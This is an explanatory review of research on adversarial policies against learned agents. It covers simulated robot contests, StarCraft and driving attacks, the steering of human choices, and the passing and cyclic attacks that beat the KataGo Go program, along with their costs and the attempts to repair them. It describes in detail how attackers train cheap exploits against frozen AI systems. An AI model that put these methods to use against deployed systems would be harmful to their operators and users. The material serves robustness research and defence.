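The defence in the theorem needs roughly the square of the attacker's computation. Głuch and colleagues take this as a rule of thumb for how much computation is enough to build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. For an attacker who uses 10^15 operations, about a second's work for a modern data-centre chip, the rule gives 10^30 operations, more than any developer is known to have used to train a model. That amount is sufficient, but a particular task may need much less.

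Głuch and colleagues prove that when a task has bounded VC dimension (a standard measure of how complicated its possible labellings are), a defence of moderate size works even against attackers with unlimited computation. The existence claim therefore does not hold for every classification task, provided that the defender may refuse to answer.

They also construct a task in which the attacker has the advantage. Half its examples are encrypted in a form that allows computation without decryption. The attacker trains a rough model, picks a point near the boundary between the model's two classes, and encrypts it. A defender can't distinguish this point from any other encrypted example and misclassifies it unusually often. If ε is the error rate of the attacker's model, the attacker needs computation of order 1/ε and can beat defenders that use up to order 1/ε². At an error rate of 1%, that is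 about 100 units of computation for the attacker and 10,000 for the defender. Repairs within the defender's computation limit can't stop the attack, so this task supports both the claim that attacks need little computation and the claim that they persist.

But a transferable attack requires something like cryptography. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with such an attack yields a pair of distributions that differ greatly but that no program within the defender's computing budget can tell apart. It is far from obvious that everyday tasks yield such a pair.

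The attacker in this theorem has to submit a batch of inputs that pass for ordinary data, but an adversarial policy doesn't have to look ordinary. Gleave and colleagues' robots lay on the ground, which any alarm could have detected, and their victims still lost. An alarm helps only if the system can act on it, as a bank does when it freezes an account. A Go program can't refuse to respond in the middle of a game; it has to move or resign. This gives some support to the deployment claim, since a guarantee that depends on being able to refuse inputs fails when the system is used where it can't.

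### Whether robustness costs performance

Robustness might also make a system worse at its ordinary job. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) study this in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, for agents that act over many steps while an adversary alters what they observe. The adversary may make only changes that leave the best action the same. Under that restriction, some policy is optimal both with and without the adversary, so in principle robustness doesn't require giving up performance.

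In practice, training against the strongest adversary severely reduced performance. Li and colleagues trained four simulated robots with three methods: standard training, training against the strongest adversary, and their own method, BARPO. They measured each robot's return (its total reward) without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Standard training: no attack / worst attack | Strongest adversary: no attack / worst attack | BARPO: no attack / worst attack |
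|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the agent's return without an attack by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training searches for a policy. Under this adversary, there are many mediocre policies that no small change improves, and training gets stuck at them. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a bad policy. BARPO instead uses an adversary that tries to change the agent's behaviour as much as possible, without directly minimising its return. This recovered most or all of the lost performance, so much of the apparent trade-off between robustness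 and performance came from the training method.

The result is relevant to the persistence claim because it shows that a repair can seem to require more than it does. But six attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and BARPO's robots still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the most damaging one. The adversary also only edits observations, whereas an opponent in a game can act in the environment and create a new situation in which the best action really is different.

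For a perfect player of a zero-sum game, the conflict between performance and robustness disappears, because equilibrium play has zero exploitability.

Performance and robustness can still conflict if performance is measured against the usual opponents. Always playing paper, for example, does better against the 40/30/30 player than the equilibrium strategy does, but it is far more exploitable. A developer who selects for win rate against a fixed set of opponents can therefore get a more exploitable system. Limited capacity can have the same effect. A network that can't represent perfect play must make errors somewhere, and the errors that do the least harm against ordinary opponents may be the ones an adversary can exploit.

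## Experiments on simulated robots, small games and people

The first controlled search for errors of this kind used simulated robots. Trapit Bansal and colleagues had built a set of two-player contests in a physics simulator called MuJoCo and published the players they had trained. Gleave and colleagues attacked those players in four contests:

- You Shall Not Pass: a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
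- Kick and Defend: one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal.
- Sumo Humans: two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins.
- Sumo Ants: the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

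Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The adversary's only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw, so nothing directed it towards blocking, tackling or confusing the victim. Training took 20 million steps, 1.5% to 2.9% of the number used to train the victim, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

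The attack took slightly more training than these percentages suggest. The researchers trained five adversaries from different random starting points and reported the best. Training all five took 100 million steps per victim, or 7% to 15% of the victim's training. They also ran a hundred trials to tune the training settings, though an attacker could reuse those settings against other victims. The attack still required much less training than the victim did.

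In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, while the ordinary blocker won 47%. In Kick and Defend, it did better than the ordinary goalkeepers against most victims. In Sumo Humans, the adversary loses at once if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. In Sumo Ants, the adversary performed poorly. The method therefore found a serious weakness in some victims but not in others trained in the same way.

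### Hiding the adversary from the victim

An adversarial blocker on the ground might win because it gets in the runner's way or because the sight of it disrupts the runner. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's joints with fixed numbers describing a typical starting position. They changed neither the runner's weights nor the blocker. The runner lost 86% of games when it could see the blocker and won 99% when it couldn't.

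Against the ordinary blocker, the same change hurt the runner, as one would expect, raising the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. These results don't support a single ranking of the two blockers, because the adversary does much better than the ordinary blocker against a runner that can see and much worse against one that can't.

The blinded runner did better because the adversary hardly obstructed it, so it could win by running as if it faced an ordinary opponent. The runner's network normally uses the opponent's position to help control its own limbs, which is useful against a blocker that is about to tackle. But when the runner saw a contorted body on the ground, it moved in ways that made it fall. An ideal player could never do worse by seeing more of a fixed opponent, since it could ignore whatever didn't help, but this runner had not learned what to ignore.

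Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses. An opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. The researchers recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity that an ordinary opponent produced. Under that model, the activity was least probable in games against the adversary, but only slightly more probable in games against the random opponent. Most strange behaviour was therefore harmless, and the adversary had learned, through training, a kind that made the victims lose.

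Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent's position takes up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, while that of a four-legged "ant" robot takes up 15, and the attack worked better on humanoids. But the ant is also harder to knock off balance than the two-legged humanoid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much the adversary controls. A cleaner test would hide some of a humanoid opponent's joints from the victim and train a new adversary for each set of hidden joints.

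### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested a repair in You Shall Not Pass by training the runner further against the adversary, using the same procedure as for the attack. This cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. A second version, trained against a random mixture of both opponents, resisted the adversary about as well and kept most of its ordinary skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57%.

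The researchers then repeated the attack on both repaired runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the unrepaired runner. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original adversary made it fall without contact.

This supports the persistence claim for one round of repair. It also gives some reason to doubt that the pattern would continue. After the repair, the adversary seems to have no longer confused the runner and to have relied on physical contact instead, and there are presumably a limited number of ways to stop a runner while lying down. Gleave and colleagues thought a larger version of the repair, with a growing pool of opponents, was promising.

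### Attackers who see less, or more

In the robot contests, the adversary could observe everything relevant to the game. Ma and colleagues asked whether an attacker can still succeed when it sees less, since obstacles, limited sensor range or restricted areas may hide part of the scene. They studied contests between teams, such as pursuers and prey, in which the victims saw the full state of the game but the attackers' view was restricted.

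Ma and colleagues' method, SUB-PLAY, trains a separate policy for each number of victims the attacker might see, and switches between them during play. Against a team of two, for example, the attacker may see none, one or both. Some cases occur too rarely to provide enough training data, so the method copies some of the experience from neighbouring cases. SUB-PLAY outperformed the attack on the robots under all three kinds of restriction on what the attacker could see. Retraining the victims was not enough to stop it, and combining several victim policies reduced its success only moderately. Ma and colleagues suggest that developers vary the policies they deploy and update them regularly, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

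Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained adversaries for a simulated football game against 20 victims. Some adversaries could observe the activity in the last layer of the victim's network at every step. After 5 million training steps, they did as well as adversaries without this access did after 50 million, which was as long as the victims had trained. How much training an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the attacker's access. This may favour the defender, because developers can usually look inside their own models and outside attackers often can't.

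Casper and colleagues count any opponent that makes the victim fail as adversarial, however it does so. Some of their attackers may have learned to play football better than the victims. If so, the amount of training they needed is weak evidence of how much an attacker needs to exploit errors.

### Attackers outside the contest

An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's contest. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that belonged to neither side, using battles from the computer game StarCraft II and a driving simulator. They assumed that the attacker knew neither the victims' rewards nor the full state of the game at each step.

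The attacker learned only at the end of each game whether the victims had succeeded. That makes learning slow, because one result has to account for many actions. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate how much each step had contributed, by requiring its estimates to add up to the final result. In one battle, this reduced the training needed from 18 million games to 2 million. The victims' success rates fell sharply in every scenario:

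| Scenario | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through a junction | 72% | 28% |

It is unclear how much of this success comes from exploiting errors, because three hostile cars can obstruct a motorway even if the other drivers make no mistakes. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving tasks for this reason, noting that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in such settings. The success rates alone don't distinguish obstruction from confusion, but a test like the one with the blinded runner would help.

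The repairs had mixed results. In one battle, retraining raised the victims' success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. In the one-against-one battle, an existing defence called PATROL raised the victim's success rate under attack from 4% to 82%. That rate fell to 38% after Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them. The victim was still harder to beat than it had been without the defence, though the comparison is rough because the number of attackers had changed.

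### Attackers that must be capable of cooperating

Obstruction is an even bigger problem in cooperative tasks. To exclude adversaries that merely sabotage the task, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could have had, even if it fails with the victim.

The paper illustrates this with a small game in which the victim chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. Option E gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. An unrestricted adversary always picks E, and the victim can learn nothing from the result. The condition rules out E because it is never a best response. Against a victim that always plays A, the adversary now picks D, which is the best response to B. The victim can respond by playing B more often. If it plays A and B equally often, it earns at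 least 0.5 on average against any partner that meets the condition.

In larger games nobody can check every possible partner, so the method adds a third player, called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to cooperate with the manipulator, while the manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that whatever the adversary learns from it will work badly with the victim. The adversary never has an incentive to sabotage. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

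They tested this in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. A victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 with its usual partner and 0 with an unrestricted adversary, which collected no coins. With one adversary that met the condition, it still scored 0.96. With another, trained so that the victim would fail but a different player would do well, it scored 0.16, a weakness that testing with only the first of these two would have missed.

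A victim that had trained against such adversaries scored 0.84 and 0.85 under the two attacks, and 0.93 in training. This is a fairly easy repair, at least for a game this small. The condition makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because the strongest adversary is by definition a best response to the victim.

### Steering people's choices

People also learn with limited memory and computation, which makes them a useful comparison. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained adversaries to influence volunteers in three laboratory tasks. Because training directly on people would have taken far too long, they fitted a small neural network, with between 3 and 10 recurrent units, to the choices of people who had done the task under ordinary conditions. They trained the adversary against this network, then tried it on new volunteers.

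The first task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare ways of influencing choices. A volunteer repeatedly picks one of two squares and learns whether the pick earned a reward. Before each pick, the adversary decides which squares will carry a reward. Its goal is to make the volunteer prefer one square over the other, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole task.

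The 157 volunteers picked the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary first created a preference for the target square by rewarding it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the volunteer was unlikely to pick that square, so most of those rewards went unseen.

In the second task, volunteers pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it couldn't see the volunteers' responses. It placed more rare symbols late in the task, when people tended to make more mistakes, but spaced them out so that people wouldn't become alert. Volunteers made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of 23%.

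The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round the volunteer received 20 units and could pass some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, produced a significantly smaller gap between the two players than either the first adversary or the random partner, so the same method can also serve a benign goal.

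These results show that learners other than neural networks trained by self-play can also be exploited. Dezfouli and colleagues also attacked Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. Under attack, the Q-learner picked the target square 73.4% of the time, close to the human figure. But each attack was specific to the kind of learner it was trained against. The adversary trained on human data got the Q-learner to pick the target square only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learning got the network that imitated people to pick it only 58.1% of the time.

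Limited capacity was much less clearly the cause. The Q-learner treats rewards as evidence about the squares, but an adversary is arranging them in response to its behaviour, and more memory wouldn't correct that error. Preferring the square that has given rewards more often so far isn't obviously a mistake, so a 70% preference doesn't measure exploitability in the strict sense. The adversary also had more power than an ordinary opponent because it controlled the rewards.

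Limited learners can protect themselves in a simpler setting. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), people played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. They learned to exploit predictable opponents and played approximately at random, which is close to equilibrium play, against opponents that could not be exploited. This fits the earlier point that the existence claim has to exclude games small enough to solve.

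The human experiments also count somewhat against the deployment claim. Unlike frozen agents, the volunteers learned throughout the task, and in the first and third tasks the adversary used that learning to steer them. It had not interacted with these people before and had only one session with each. But it needed data from hundreds of similar people, and someone attacking a newly built system may not have comparable data.

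### Whether the machine victims were simply weak

The robot experiments identify causes unusually well. Blinding the runner changes one thing and reverses the result, and few later attacks have such a clear control. But the clearest evidence comes from You Shall Not Pass, which had only one trained runner. The 86% win rate, the 99% recovery and the repair test therefore all concern a single network, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

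Some of the other victims were poor players. In Kick and Defend, the kickers lost 30% to 50% of games against goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all. The StarCraft victims had mostly shown their skill against the game's built-in opponents, which is a modest test. If all exploitable systems were like these, the natural conclusion would be that they needed more training.

The blinded runner is a partial answer to this objection. It had the same weights as the runner that kept falling, and it reached the finish line in 99% of games, so it had the physical skill to win. The sighted runner could not ignore a harmless opponent, and longer training against more varied opponents might have taught it to. To find out whether such gaps close as skill increases, researchers needed a victim whose competence was not in question, so they turned to KataGo.

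## Experiments on a superhuman Go program

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and volunteers have since contributed computing time to its training. Wang and colleagues attacked it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and Wu had already fixed several weaknesses that players had noticed in similar programs. For example, such programs often misread "ladders", long diagonal chases that beginners learn to follow early on, so Wu gave KataGo a hand-written routine for reading them.

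The attacks depend on a few rules of Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Under the rules used here, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in areas bordered only by their stones. White gets a bonus of 6.5 points for moving second.

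### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can play directly from the move probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional when it plays this way.

Normally KataGo also searches ahead. Each step of the search, called a visit, starts from the current position, follows moves that the search has already considered, and adds one new position for the network to evaluate. At each of its own turns along the way, KataGo follows the move with the highest value of

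V + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

where V is the average evaluation of the positions already searched after that move, p is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of positions searched from this point on, n is the number searched after the move itself, and α is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. At the opponent's turns, it applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the visits run out, KataGo favours the move it has explored most. By the researchers' estimate, 128 visits a move are enough to make it stronger than any human.

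The formula makes the search depend on the network's outputs. A move with a probability of 0.001 gets an exploration bonus 500 times smaller than an equally unexplored move with a probability of 0.5. If the network wrongly evaluates a group as safe, moves that would save the group seem to gain nothing, and the search may neglect them until it happens to reach the capture.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

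Wang and colleagues trained an adversary using most of KataGo's self-play procedure, but had it play a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started from random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40.

The adversary also needed a different kind of search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but this adversary plays nothing like KataGo. So at each of KataGo's turns in the search, the adversary ran KataGo's network and sampled a move from the resulting probabilities. This needs only gray-box access, but it underestimates KataGo's strength because it models KataGo without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns, which multiplies the computation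 by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers trained with the first version.

A player with random weights loses practically every game to KataGo and so has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move to a later one each time it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, once the adversary reached the strongest network, the researchers raised that network's visits step by step from 1 to 131,072.

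### The passing attack

The first successful adversary takes a corner of the board, leaves KataGo nearly everything else, and places a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture them, but it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while most of KataGo's area counts for neither player because the empty points there border stones of both colours.

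This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used at most about 0.13% as much computation.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's far smaller network predicted the final margin in these games to within about two points. It had trained on such games and KataGo hadn't, so KataGo probably lacked relevant experience, not capacity.

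A small amount of search is enough to defeat the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits a move, the adversary won 15% of games with its usual search and 88% when it modelled KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with exact modelling, and from 32 visits on it couldn't exploit KataGo at all.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack with a hand-written rule. The patched KataGo may pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. It won all 1,000 test games against the passing adversary and was nearly as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version.

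But the rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. Late in the game, a player can need to pass to do this, which the rule forbids. Another adversary, trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the patched version but lost to the unpatched one. This slightly supports the persistence claim, though a more carefully written rule might remove the problem.

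### Whether the passing attack exploits a scoring convention

Human Go players normally agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. By that convention, KataGo would have won the games it lost to the passing adversary. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, several Go players argued that the researchers had only beaten a scoring rule. One suggested that KataGo deserved praise for playing as its human users would want.

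Wang and colleagues scored the games with a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without any agreement between the players. KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The researchers report that the set they used was at least as common in that training as any other. They also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. One critic claimed that the attack used different rules from KataGo's training, but withdrew the claim after checking the definitions.

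KataGo without search makes a real mistake by the rules it is playing under, and the best evidence for this is the effect of search. With a few dozen visits, the same network under the same rules stops passing, because the search finds that two passes lose the game. If KataGo were passing because it was playing to win under human rules, looking further ahead would not change its move.

A narrower objection still seems right. The passing attack shows that one component of KataGo, the network, is easy to exploit, but it is weak evidence about the program people use. The network is meant to suggest moves for the search, and hardly anyone uses KataGo without search. According to a participant in the discussion, Wu found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the faulty passes.

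### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated their procedure against the patched KataGo, which could no longer lose by passing too soon. The adversary went through several strategies. About 40% of the way through training, it lured KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. This strategy beat KataGo without search but almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary then settled on a strategy involving groups that form a ring, and towards the end of training it began to win even when KataGo used search.

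The final adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits is about 17,000 times as many as the adversary used, and takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72% win rate comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker for a given number of visits.

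In one game, the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. White opened badly, and before the tenth move KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90%. At move 20, White started a small group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it, and by normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere, White stayed close to the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre.

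Starting at move 74, White built a second, looser ring around the stones that surrounded its small group, over more than a hundred moves. KataGo's stones now formed a closed loop, with White's small group inside and White's other stones outside. KataGo could still have saved the loop with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. At move 189, White closed the last way out. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

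For most of such a game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The researchers published game records under the title *Cyclic attack*. In the sample against KataGo at 4,096 visits, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points, and its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it loses heavily if the capture fails.

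The scoring objection doesn't apply here, because the adversary takes KataGo's stones by ordinary capture, and they would count as lost under any human convention. The attack works against the version patched not to pass early, and the unpatched version loses about as often, so neither passing nor the patch explains the losses.

### How far more search helps

More search makes KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary while using 1,600 visits. In each game, they found the last position from which KataGo could still have won and let it search that position for longer. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

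Further training let the adversary offset some of this improvement. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, its traps closed an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. Against ten million visits, the final adversary's traps closed an average of 8.4 moves after that point, so the search had to look further ahead to reach the capture. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

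Unlimited search would eventually find the right move in any position, so these results apply only to practical amounts of search. The win rates also understate KataGo's weakness. In the 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, but in five of those it had a winning position and then blundered. In all five, it found the right move when it modelled KataGo's search more accurately.

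### What the network misjudges

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in most of its layers information travels only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network would have to pass running totals along the stones. If a total of three arrives from the east and a stone has one liberty of its own, the network can pass four to the west.

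This works for a chain of stones with two ends. In a ring, a running total can pass all the way around and include the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might appear to have ten or fifteen. The network could avoid this by tracking which stones it had already counted, but that method is more complicated to learn. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play provided little training signal for this method.

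Several observations suggest that the ring itself causes the error. Wu reported that editing a position to break the ring consistently removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group stays surrounded. The error occurs whether most of the liberties are inside the ring or outside. The adversary also plays on smaller boards, but it builds rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network. They compared positions that differed by only one or two stones, which completed or broke a ring without materially changing the state of the game. In the network's 26th layer, two or three channels (each a set of values, one for each point on the board) differed clearly between these positions across the whole board. Those channels showed no such difference when the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone. The same channels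 had also changed in a later KataGo network trained on ring positions. This doesn't locate the source of the error, because the two networks began to differ several layers earlier.

None of this directly shows that the network counts liberties twice. The essay's author doubted that Wu's account was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that KataGo solves them only when there is no large ring. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that convolution and scarce data together cause the error.

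A later experiment suggests that the vulnerability does not require convolution. The researchers trained a Go program whose network can relate distant points on the board directly, and it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on their website. The rarity of rings in training is therefore the better-supported part of Wu's explanation. Rarity in training also fits the passing attack, where KataGo's network failed on positions that a much smaller network judged well.

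### Other Go programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tried the adversary on two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict both opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers pointed out that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the top 250 or so.

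The adversary itself plays like a beginner. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to *Human games*. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. These tests are limited because the adversary used KataGo's network to predict human moves, as it did against KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo.

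One of those versions, an early and much weaker KataGo network, resisted the late adversary better than the strong one did. The researchers' Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied games from an intermediate stage of training, when the weak network was already losing less often. The network didn't seem to anticipate the traps, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Stronger players leave out such moves because they waste points against ordinary opponents.

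Pelrine also learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the same server. In the other game he captured the ring but didn't gain enough points to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the attack successfully against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt.

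Wu tested ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them badly. The low transfer rates are therefore probably due more to the attack being aimed at a different program than to any real resistance. But all of these programs learned by a similar method, so they are not independent evidence about learned systems in general.

The attack's transfer to other programs also weakens the deployment claim. An attacker who can't query a particular program can study a similar public one and use the same attack on the target. Limiting queries to one system therefore protects it less when other systems share its weaknesses, although finding this attack still required unlimited practice against a frozen KataGo.

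### How cheap the attacks were

The passing attack and the cyclic attack differ in cost by a factor of about a hundred:

| Adversary | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 20.4 | 0.13% | 99.9% against no search |
| Cyclic, early version | 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% against 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic, later version | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% against 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic, final version | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% against 4,096 visits |

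The percentages may be slightly too high, because 15,881 GPU-days is a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. But they also exclude the experiments that led up to each adversary's training.

At $1 per processor-hour, the passing attack would cost about $490, the final cyclic attack $53,000 and KataGo's training $381,000. A hobbyist could afford the passing attack. The cyclic attack would be a serious expense for most individuals but a small one for a company or a government. It would cost 14% as much as training KataGo. For a victim that cost $100 million to train, the same share would be $14 million, which almost no one could afford.

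Most of the compute used for the cyclic attack went to KataGo's search. The final adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but late in the adversary's training KataGo was searching up to 131,072 positions for every move. Search didn't protect KataGo, but it greatly increased the compute needed to find an exploit.

The 0.13% figure also makes the attacker look stronger than it is, because the passing adversary used 600 visits a move against an opponent that didn't search at all. Tseng and colleagues use a measure that allows the adversary no more computation per move than its victim, so this result doesn't qualify. The cyclic adversary's games against KataGo at 4,096 visits do qualify, and they show that winning half the games takes at most 4.7% of the computation used to train KataGo. A better method might lower that further. For this victim, that is good evidence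 that finding an attack takes little computation compared with training.

In the discussion of the passing attack, a specialist in multi-agent systems objected that textbooks already covered how simple self-play can fail to produce unexploitable players. The researchers answered that most of the machine-learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail. Both can be true, because the theory gave reason to think that KataGo was exploitable, but only an experiment could show whether finding an exploit would take twenty GPU-days or twenty million.

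Pelrine, a strong amateur, needed only to study some games to use the cyclic attack, though a beginner probably couldn't carry it out. He needed no computing time of his own, because the original search had produced a strategy simple enough for a person to understand and remember. The 2,223 GPU-days were therefore needed only once, to discover the weakness, and any good player can now exploit it with little extra effort.

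That discovery doesn't seem to have been easy without a trained adversary. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before them. Publishing it also helped the defender, as Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022.

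## Experiments in repairing the Go program

After David Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, newer networks stopped losing to the original cyclic adversary. But that adversary had trained against an older network, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against KataGo's repaired networks. They also trained adversaries against two repairs of their own. Their study is the main test of the claim that exploitability persists.

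### Three measures of robustness

One measure of robustness is whether the program makes blunders that a person would avoid. An observer who knew where the program would go wrong could hand those decisions to a human player of ordinary skill. If the player, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better, the program is not "human-robust". "Intentionally" excludes beginners whose needless moves happen to save a group.

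Another is how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats the program.

The researchers also measure how much extra search helps the victim. A program that searches more should win more often against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If its results improve more slowly against an adversary than against the copy, the program is poor at finding its own mistakes by searching.

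A program can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an attack that took little training may stop working once the victim searches further.

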